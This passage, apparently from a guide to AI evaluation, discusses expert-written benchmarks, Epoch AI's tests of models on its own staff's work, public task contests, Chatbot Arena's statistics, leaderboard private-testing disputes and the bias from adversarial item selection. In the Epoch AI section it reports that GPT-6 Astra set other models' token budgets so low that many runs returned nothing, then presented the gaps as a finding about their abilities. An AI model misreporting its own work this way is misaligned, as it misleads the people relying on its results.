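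*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved 28% of FrontierMath's supposedly challenging Tier 3 problems, barely below its average for the whole test. A problem that is hard for a mathematician because it combines two distant fields can be much easier for a model that has learned from the literature of both.

Human results on FrontierMath are hard to interpret too. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams, with internet access. They had four and a half hours for 23 questions, less than 12 minutes each. The model o4-mini scored 22%, beating the average team, but it solved fewer problems than the eight teams did between them. With a week for each question, the teams might have done far better.

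In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, so some of the models' earlier failures were probably caused by errors in the answer key.

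Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which require practical experience with laboratory methods and with working out why an experiment has failed. Some of this knowledge could help people do harm as well as good, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

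The low human score of 21.1% needs explaining before anyone uses it as a standard for models. Virologists may specialise so narrowly that few can troubleshoot a technique they don't use themselves, or the answer keys may reflect the habits of particular laboratories. An evaluator could test these explanations by giving each question to several people who use that technique in different laboratories. Whatever the explanation, a model can beat the human score and still get most of the answers wrong. The test also measures knowledge, which isn't enough to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

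GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the United States' GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60% digital. Professionals created 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and the writers revised it between reviews.

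Professionals from the same occupation graded the results by comparing the human's and the model's work without being told which was which. This blinding was imperfect because Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time. In the original study, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

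Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top score on GDPval had risen to 74% by February 2026. They think the benchmark is less realistic than it looks. Each request gives the model exactly the information it needs, whereas an office worker has to find the right file among many and ask colleagues what the client meant. About 5% of the tasks are also out of date. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period has passed.

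An evaluator can make a test more realistic by buying completed work instead of commissioning new tasks. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, and its makers paid an average of $41 per sample. At its release, the best AI agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are far below those on GDPval, but the gap is poor evidence of how much difficulty the realism adds. The index's projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, and most are multimedia work, such as animation and product design, which is hard for models.

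For TheoPhysEval, physicists contributed 50 problems whose answers, as far as the organisers knew, had never been published. Some problems came from their research notes. More often, contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer didn't help in guessing the new one. For example, one problem moved a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to redo the work. A problem would typically take a world expert a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

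To automate marking, the organisers supplied numerical values so that each solution ended in numbers rather than a formula, which a model might write in several equivalent ways. They asked for the hardest problems contributors could think of but did not reject any for being solvable by a model. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The year before, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, had reported that models could not solve most of the benchmark's research-level problems.

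The organisers at first thought that Astra had made several more errors. When they went back to the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the contributors' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each case. Comparing the solutions with Astra's answers had in effect served as the second expert's check. This check takes less work before the test than after, and it is more useful if it includes some of the answers on which the model and the key agree, since both may contain the same mistake.

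Marking only the final number also has a drawback. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a correct number does not by itself make an analytical argument valid. It has models derive published results and then rework them under changed conditions, so someone must write scoring criteria for the argument. TheoPhysEval can show that a model can carry out a well-defined calculation. But a large part of a physicist's job is deciding which calculation is worth doing, and Chandra and colleagues say the models they have used are still poor at this.

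### Testing models on the evaluator's own work

An organisation can also test a model on tasks its own staff do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends picking tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. The staff are the experts here, since they already know what acceptable work looks like from producing it.

Epoch AI tried this on a larger scale in October 2026, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in that month's *Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The evaluators scored the output against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague.

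In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric. The researchers still count this as failure, because they would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back for revision. In one experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could generate) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. An answer key would probably not have caught this, because its writer would have had to foresee the mistake.

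In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November *Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index. Anyone who judged the model by that record alone could easily have overestimated how well it would do Epoch AI's work.

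Hong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that benchmarks and real work can diverge because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models towards the benchmarks. However, a set of 11 tasks is too small for close comparisons between models. If the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, which is a guess, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The 95% margin would be about 15 points either way, so the test could not reliably separate two models that differ by less.

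The standard also comes from one small research group, whose staff were judging whether a machine could do their jobs. Another employer might rank the models differently, so each organisation has reason to run its own version, which it can do without hiring anyone.

### Weaknesses of expert writing

Expert-written tests are often small. If a model scores $p$ on $n$ items, and those items are a random sample of all the items that the experts might have written, the 95% margin of error is roughly

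$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets half the items right, that gives:

| Test | Items | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | 50 | ±14 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | ±9 |
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | ±7 |
| GPQA | 448 | ±5 |

These margins apply to a single score. Comparing two models on the same items is usually more precise, because both face the same easy and hard questions. In TheoPhysEval, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two models were equally good, one of them would solve all three of those problems 25% of the time by chance. So 50 problems are too few to rank these two models, but they are enough to separate Astra from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 problems and none that Astra missed. A small test is therefore most useful for finding large differences.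 Running each model several times also helps. One of Opus's failures came from repeatedly hitting a limit on output length, and it solved the same problem in another run.

Test organisers tend to recruit experts they know. TheoPhysEval recruited physicists this way, and it has seven problems in quantum field theory but only two in particle physics. It explains that some fields naturally produce more calculations with checkable answers. That is fair, but it means the test covers the checkable part of physics rather than physics as a whole. GDPval avoids relying on personal networks by choosing occupations from national statistics before hiring anyone.

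*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake, because the most advanced models will matter far more in some fields than in others. GDPx leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. Both choices are defensible, since GDPval suits a question about office work in general and GDPx suits one about where expensive models will be worth their price. The evaluator needs to decide which question to ask before recruiting experts, or the answer will depend on who happened to be available.

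Experts in the same field also share assumptions that they no longer notice. Two of the TheoPhysEval problems did not fully specify their conventions, and the organisers accepted either convention after an automated analysis of the answers revealed the problem, which was only after the final runs. In the pharmacy example, every reviewer might assume that a father takes one tablet a day because the label says so, while his daughter may know that he takes two when he feels unwell. A second pharmacist from another country might notice a difference in prescribing habits, but would probably make the same assumption about the tablets. Correcting it takes a patient or a relative, whose time costs much less per hour than a pharmacist's.

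Cost is the most common reason not to use experts, and grading can cost more than writing. For GDPval, OpenAI collected three products from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each product, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model takes roughly a year of one person's work, and this must be repeated for every new model. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It is good enough for tracking progress during development, although OpenAI still recommends human graders.

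When a test has definite answers, experts spend almost all their time writing and checking it. Running it afterwards can be cheap, as with TheoPhysEval, where testing Astra on all 50 problems cost $116. The cost per model falls each time the test is reused. An evaluator with little money can reserve expert graders for tasks where a plausible mistake would be dangerous, and use answer keys elsewhere. Cutting the writers' pay is riskier. Brand and Burnham note that poorly paid writers may leave out the details that make a task realistic, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GDPval's writers earned.

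Finally, a question can be hard only because it is obscure. Almost no biologist could name a reagent that one laboratory used in 1994, but knowing it would not demonstrate skill. GPQA's non-experts offer partial protection because they show that an answer is not easy to find online, but a trivial answer that is nowhere online will also pass that check. The blind expert is a better safeguard. If specialists in the same technique don't know the answer and, once they see it, can't explain why anybody would need it, the item should be removed.

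Obscurity is also a poor way to make a test hard for a model. One of the published TheoPhysEval problems is deliberately terse and uses vocabulary that most physicists would not know. Yet without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the 50 problems, many of which depend on formulas from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature. A problem that is hard only because of a rare term or a forgotten formula may therefore stump every human checker but be easy for the model. Evaluators can look for such problems by giving the checkers the relevant paper and a glossary, then seeing whether the problems become easy for them.

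## Collecting tasks and prompts from the public

An open invitation can reach people whom no evaluator would have thought to hire. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) describes a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience who knew of fatal accidents in which people had not followed safety protocols. He built a benchmark from what he had learned on the job to test whether AI could help him prevent more such accidents. Kang and Aaron work for Kaggle, a data science platform with more than 30 million users. Kang says the engineer's material was not on the web and wastewater is not an immediate commercial priority for AI companies.

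The engineer contributed a finished task, with a way to mark the responses. Most people will never do that much work, but millions type questions into chatbots every day. An evaluator can collect those prompts instead, although they come without an answer key.

### Open calls for whole tasks

The best-known early call for tasks produced BIG-bench, which Aarohi Srivastava and co-authors published in 2022. Anyone could propose a task by opening a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's files) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most contributors supplied a file of questions and answers. Others wrote a short program that could question the model over several turns. Reviewers commented in public, and contributors of accepted tasks became co-authors of the paper. BIG-bench contained 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects including chess, Swahili proverbs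 and films described in emoji.

Public review could catch a badly built task, but it did not make the tasks comparable. Some had a few dozen questions and others had thousands. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on 32 questions and less than 2 points on 3,200, so an average that counts small and large tasks equally is partly noise. Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues dropped tasks for reasons such as having too few questions or no human scores, and kept 23 on which the best models had not yet beaten the average human. Developers have often reported results on those 23 tasks alone.

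Co-authorship also mostly attracts researchers. Cash might bring in other people. In 2026, Kaggle offered cash prizes in a competition, run with Google DeepMind, to build benchmarks for five abilities: learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning. The organisers chose these five out of ten because they thought existing tests covered them worst. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 each for the two best entries for each ability, and $25,000 each for the four best overall. Dividing the prizes this way encourages people to enter the less popular categories, and BIG-bench had no comparable way of doing so.

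On Kaggle's platform, an entrant writes a prompt and one or more checks in Python code, groups these into tasks, and runs them on a selection of models. In Kang and Aaron's example, the prompt asks what gets wetter as it dries, and the check passes any response that contains the word "towel". This check is quick to write, but it would also pass "It can't be a towel." When a simple rule isn't enough, the entrant can have another model judge the response. Kaggle also provides access to the models, because entrants might not be able to afford to take part if they had to pay five companies separately.

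Lothian (2026), an entrant in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, tested planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A standard optimisation program can find the best possible schedule, so Lothian could score each response against it from 0 to 100 instead of just passing or failing it. A program also generates the problems, which have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. The models averaged 81.5 on the small problems, 58.3 on the medium ones and 28.6 on the large ones. Among the four highest-placed models, Claude Opus 4.6 came last on the medium problems but second on the large ones. A single average doesn't show this change in rank, and neither would results from a contest that allowed only one size of problem.

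*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes an entry by zxsimon and a partner that won a prize for executive functions. The entry is a set of simple turn-based games whose goals or rules may change halfway through. In one, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time, called this a critical mistake, and then kept building.

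The two designers wanted games that are easy for people, and all five of their human testers found the battle games trivial. That is encouraging, but five people are too few to be sure. Even if all five had won every game, up to 45% of people could still lose, at 95% confidence. A full run also took a lot of computing, with eight versions of the games, 100 scenarios for each and often 20 turns or more per game, so Kaggle increased the designers' computing budget. zxsimon admits there is no evidence yet that a high score predicts good performance on real work.

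Somebody then has to judge the entries, and Kang says that assessing creativity still takes human experts, who are hard to get to agree. After the contest results came out in June, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that a model had written one of the winning entries. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* relays these complaints without confirming them. Even if they are true, a benchmark with clumsy, machine-written documentation can still have sound items. Good documentation doesn't guarantee correct answer keys either, so judges need to try some of the items themselves, as a second expert would, instead of relying mostly on the documentation.

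Other calls give even more weight to the write-up. DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026) offered $2,500, shared between five winners, for a benchmark on any subject and a post about the results. According to the announcement, the most compelling entries will go beyond reporting numbers. Turing's *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge* is stricter about the task, which must reflect real work and use real data, but its judges also look for creativity and clear organisation. Such rules suit an evaluator who wants new ideas for tests, but one who needs 500 reliable items should pay for each item that passes checking, because otherwise entrants will spend their time on the write-up.

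Google DeepMind's current contest asks for everyday questions that models get wrong. The $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise rather than cash, according to Rojas, and winning entries may shape later versions of Humanity's First Exam. The contest closes on 15 December 2026. Merchandise is less likely than $25,000 in cash to attract people who only want money, but it also gives entrants little reason to spend a week checking an answer.

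Humanity's First Exam had already used the public's ideas without asking for finished tasks. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which new models made elementary mistakes, and sorted the mistakes into five broad areas. They then built a pilot set of 500 prompts, which also drew on public lists of failures and on elementary exams, and used it to identify 23 narrower abilities. Finally, they wrote new prompts themselves for each ability, which avoids testing models on prompts that have already gone viral. However, people share failures that are funny or absurd, such as a chatbot miscounting coffee mugs, and probably wouldn't share a slightly wrong dose of a medicine even if they noticed it.

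### Prompts from ordinary use

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains how the platform collects prompts and votes.

A visitor first accepts terms that allow the site to publish the conversation, then types a prompt. The site doesn't suggest prompts, because its designers want variety. Two models respond side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting for one of the two models, calling it a tie, or marking both responses as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The researchers discard conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer, since those votes may not have been blind.

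Visitors compare responses instead of scoring them because it would be hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same rubric. Two people might give the same response a 7 and a 5 out of 10, but both can say which of two responses they prefer.

Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. By spring 2025 the platform, then called LMArena, had more than three million votes and more than 400 models (LMArena, 2025). More recently, Arena reported over five million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month, which is more prompts than any expert panel could write in that time.

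### From votes to a ranking

If every model had met every other model equally often, an evaluator could rank them by the share of votes they won. In practice, some models face mostly strong opponents and others mostly weak ones. Chiang and colleagues correct for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength $\xi$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

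A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

Suppose that A beats B in 300 of 400 votes and B beats C in 200 of 300, ignoring ties. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so their strengths differ by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so their strengths differ by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If C's strength is 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The formula then gives A odds of 3 × 2, or 6 to 1, against C, which means A would be predicted to win 86% of votes even though no votes have compared the two directly.

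This prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If A is good at programming and C is good at poetry, A may well lose to C when most visitors want poems. The ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask for, and it can change when the visitors change, even if the models stay the same.

Arena displays models' strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Distinguishing 51.4% from an even split at 95% confidence would take roughly 4,600 votes between the two models. Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard are therefore easy to overinterpret. To account for this in the ranking, Chiang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each model and rank one model below another only if their intervals do not overlap.

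To reduce the number of votes it needs, the platform also tends to pair models whose relative standing is uncertain, and it adjusts its calculations to account for this. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The benefit was much smaller for the overall scores, for which this method needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200.

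The formula can only compare models with each other, because the predicted win rates would stay the same if every model's strength rose by 1. It can't show whether any model is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on Arena to study how people's standards rise over time. It can do this because many of the models are fixed versions that the public has judged for months. If people now expect more from both responses, they may press "both are bad" more often without changing the ranking. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe enough to release should look at the "both are bad" votes separately, and then read the conversations.

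### How varied the prompts are and how good the votes are

To measure how varied the prompts were, Chiang and colleagues compressed each prompt's embedding from 1,536 numbers to five, then used a clustering program to find groups of at least 32 similar prompts. They found 600 groups, on subjects including poetry, programming, mathematics and medicine. The largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

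This is good evidence that visitors ask about many different things. But the count of 600 depends on the minimum group size, and a long list of topics can still leave out most of the people who use AI. In a coverage grid, these conversations fill many topic columns but leave whole user rows almost empty. The researchers expect that their visitors are mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Of the conversations, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, with less than 2% in any other language. Visitors must also be willing to have their conversations published, which may discourage a daughter from typing in her father's prescriptions.

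Some topics reveal differences between models much better than others. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and GPT-4-Turbo may be biased because it belongs to the same family as GPT-4. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance. A crowd that asks mainly for film recommendations would therefore rate the two models about equally.

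To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues drew 160 battles at random between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same responses without knowing which model had written which. They looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The crowd agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 90% of cases for one weaker model and 79% for the other. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

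Those percentages are high partly because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama-2-13b, it won 81.2% according to the crowd and 89.4% according to one of the experts. Two people who voted at random in those proportions would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or 74.6%, of cases. The crowd and this expert agreed in only 72.8%, so Cohen's kappa is about −0.07. For the other three crowd-expert comparisons, kappa is roughly 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42. These calculations treat every vote as a choice of winner, and ties would change them somewhat, but they suggest that a single crowd vote is weak evidence about a single response.

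The crowd did much better on average. Like the experts, it rated GPT-4-Turbo far above both of the other models. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of votes, so the average vote may be enough for ranking models.

Collecting more votes does not correct a mistake that most voters make. A thousand worried relatives may all prefer a chatbot that wrongly approves an antibiotic, so public votes are a poor substitute for an answer key. They work best for questions of taste and clarity, which the public is best placed to judge.

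### Repeated prompts, idle voters and style

A popular prompt can distort the ranking. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 votes between two models come from people who all saw the same riddle on social media. One model always solves it, the other never does, and they split the remaining votes evenly. The first model then wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 Elo points. Evaluators comparing ability should count near-identical prompts as one, but those estimating how satisfied users will be should perhaps keep the duplicates, since real users also repeat each other's prompts.

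Other repeated prompts come from people playing with the site. Chiang and colleagues found visitors who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered gibberish. They tried to detect such people automatically by comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At up to five points in a visitor's first 100 votes, they ran a statistical test of whether the votes were too unusual to be due to chance. They chose the points at random so that visitors couldn't behave well only when a test was due.

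The researchers tested this method on 25 visitors they had already identified as abnormal and 25 normal ones. With the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of whom were abnormal. The paper calls this a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged people who were abnormal. The method missed the other 12 abnormal visitors, almost half. It is reasonably safe for deciding whose votes to discard, but an evaluator can't assume that the remaining votes all come from normal visitors.

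Sincere voters can also be swayed by how a response looks. Long answers with headings and bullet points may seem more thorough than they are. Since 2024, the platform has tried to separate style from substance by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\xi_A - \xi_B) + \beta(z_A - z_B)]}}$$

Here $z$ measures a feature of the response, such as its length, and $\beta$ is how strongly that feature attracts votes. The computer estimates $\beta$ along with the models' strengths. For example, if models A and B are equally strong, A's responses are one unit longer and $\beta$ is 0.25, A will win 56% of the votes. The original formula would give A a 43-point lead, whereas the new one attributes the whole lead to length.

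The correction can go too far, because longer answers are sometimes better. A safe answer to the daughter's question about warfarin has to be longer than "yes". If better models tend to write longer responses for good reasons, the formula will attribute some of their quality to style. It makes sense to publish rankings with and without the correction, and to be suspicious of a model that ranks much lower with it.

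Features other than length and layout could also distract voters. Arena observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and set out to test whether this helped them in the ranking. The platform can only adjust for features that somebody has thought to measure, so such corrections have no natural end.

### Choosing the difficult prompts

Many ordinary prompts hardly distinguish between models, so researchers have tried to select prompts that do. Chiang and colleagues built an early set of such prompts, Arena Bench, by sampling challenging questions from each of their topic groups. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap between the leading commercial models and the best open ones was wider on Arena Bench than on MT-Bench, a common test at the time.

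Tianle Li, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues created Arena-Hard in 2024, starting from 200,000 Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts by topic and had a language model check each one for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They then drew 500 prompts from topics that scored well. A language model compares each new model's responses with those of a fixed baseline, so testing doesn't have to wait for public votes.

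WildBench, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues also released in 2024, selects 1,024 tasks from over a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. Several models rate each task's difficulty, and the researchers leave out tasks that every model rates as easy. A model then judges the responses using a checklist for each task, which works like a simple rubric and should make the judgement less dependent on general impressions.

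Both methods make the prompts much less representative. In the 2024 Arena data, requests for poetry made up 1.1% of prompts and requests for Python games 0.2%. If a benchmark takes the same number of prompts from each topic, any given prompt about Python games is more than five times as likely to be selected as one about poetry. Sampling this way helps to separate models, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how satisfied a typical visitor would be.

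The filters can also remove important prompts that look easy. The daughter's question about warfarin and co-trimoxazole is short and plainly worded, so a filter that selects for complex wording or several steps of reasoning may reject it, even though a pharmacist knows why it is hard. A model that fails to identify the interaction will therefore both answer the question wrongly and rate it as easy. A domain expert should check a random sample of the rejected prompts, as with conversations in which the crowd noticed nothing wrong.

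LMArena now has a ranking for demanding prompts, called Arena Expert. It uses the ranking to compare how models perform on expert and general prompts, and says that the ranking separates leading models well. The label "expert" applies only to the prompts, and voters may be unable to tell which of the two answers is right. The most useful contributors, like the wastewater engineer, can both ask the question and judge the response, but they are hard to identify on an anonymous website.

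### The dispute over private testing

Once customers and investors pay attention to a public ranking, developers have a reason to aim for it. In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, different from the one Meta released to the public, placed near the top of the leaderboard. The platform responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human preferences, and said it would update its policies to prevent similar confusion in future (Willison, 2025). Some weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the released version ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for the leaderboard (Willison, 2025).

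*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published at the end of that month, argued that the problem went well beyond one model. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the platform before releasing Llama 4. Private testing allows a developer to publish only the best result and withdraw the rest.

If all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. This excess is due to luck, and it fades if the platform scores the chosen variant again on fresh votes. If the variants really differ, the best one will still lead on fresh votes because Arena's visitors prefer it. That advantage is real, but it may come from a warmer tone or longer answers and matter little to anyone else.

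The paper's other main complaint was about unequal access to data. Developers receive some of their models' conversations with users on the platform. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the platform's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

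This shows that training on the crowd's prompts can greatly improve a model's score on similar prompts. It is less direct evidence about the live leaderboard, because a language model grades answers on Arena-Hard, while people vote on Arena. It also doesn't show that the large companies trained on their data in this way, only that they would have had a reason to.

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that it had tried to honour every developer's requests for tests and that a developer who asked for more tests than its rivals had not been favoured. Private testing was no secret by then, since LMArena had publicly celebrated more than 300 pre-release tests two days before the paper appeared. The platform also objected that the paper's statistical simulation treated the variants as equally good, when developers submit several to find out which one people prefer.

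That is a fair defence of testing variants, which is a sensible way to develop a product, but a weaker defence of not publishing the results of the unsuccessful ones. A reader who sees a score of 1,400 cannot tell whether it came from a single attempt or from the best of 27. Equal permission to run tests also benefits a company more if it can afford to train dozens of variants. A platform could address much of this by publishing the number of variants beside each score, and by calculating the score only from votes cast after the developer had chosen a variant.

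## Selecting items that current models fail

Evaluators can make a test harder by selecting items that a model gets wrong. They may filter existing items, dropping those the model answers correctly, or use model-in-the-loop collection, in which writers see the model's response to each draft and keep trying until it fails. Both methods produce adversarial items, which are written or chosen because a model fails on them. Such items are useful for exposing weaknesses, but a score on them can be misleading, especially for the model used to select them.

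### Writing against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write sentences that a model would mislabel, over three rounds. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. A worker on Mechanical Turk read a short passage and received one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The worker then wrote a sentence that fit the label and immediately saw the probability that the model gave each label. If the model chose the right one, the worker tried another sentence, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed failure.

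One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play, after which the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the chanting, but the model answered "neither".

After each round, the researchers trained stronger models on the new sentences and started again. Confirmed failures fell from 18.3% of the sentences in the first round to 8.1% in the second. The share of apparent failures that the checkers confirmed also fell, from 62% to 49%. By the second round, a disagreement between the worker and the model was about as likely to come from a bad item as from a real failure, so checking matters more as models improve.

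Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public website, Dynabench, with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. They put the cost of an Adversarial NLI item at about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for items in two ordinary datasets. The extra cost could be worthwhile if the harder items stay useful for longer.

On Dynabench, both crowdworkers and expert linguists try to fool models. Crowdworkers can make many attempts cheaply, which works well while failures are common. Once failures are rare, trial and error becomes expensive, and someone who knows where models tend to go wrong should find failures faster. Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to succeed more often for this reason. Hate speech had the highest rate of confirmed failures on the site, 43.9%, and was the task for which the organisers trained analysts instead of using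 crowdworkers. But the tasks also used different models and instructions, so the higher rate is weak evidence that expertise helps.

In some subjects, as with the question about warfarin, only an expert would know when the model had failed. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used experts throughout. For each of 30 languages, three professional linguists wrote sentences and tested them on five models, which had to judge whether each sentence contained a grammatical error. A sentence qualified if at least two models judged it incorrectly. Three of the five models accepted a Finnish sentence in which "to Thailand" has the wrong ending (*Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*).

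The linguists earned money only for sentences that qualified, so they had a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two colleagues therefore reviewed each sentence without knowing which models had failed on it, and the reviews eliminated about 17% of the candidates.

### Why selection lowers a model's score

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Suppose that a model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and that an evaluator tries each item once and keeps only the failures. An item stays in the test with probability $1 - p_i$. If the model then takes the finished test, its expected score is

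$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

where $E$ means the average over the original pool.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 harder items correctly and an 80% chance for each of 100 easier ones, so it scores 50% overall. On average, the filter keeps 80 of the harder items and 20 of the easier ones. When the model takes this 100-item test, it gets 16 items from each group right, for a score of 32%.

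A second model also averages 50% on the full pool, but the items that are hard for it are unrelated to those that are hard for the first model. Because the filter has not disproportionately removed the second model's best items, that model still scores 50%, and the two equally good models now appear to be 18 percentage points apart.

More generally, let $q_i$ be another model's chance of answering item $i$ correctly. If the filtering model averages $\mu$ on the full pool and the other model averages $\nu$, the other model's expected score on the kept items is

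$$\nu - \frac{\text{Cov}(p, q)}{1 - \mu}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(p, q)$, is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same items, and zero if their strengths are unrelated. For the filtering model itself, the covariance is the variance of $p$, which is 0.09 in the example. Dividing this by 0.5 gives the drop of 18 points.

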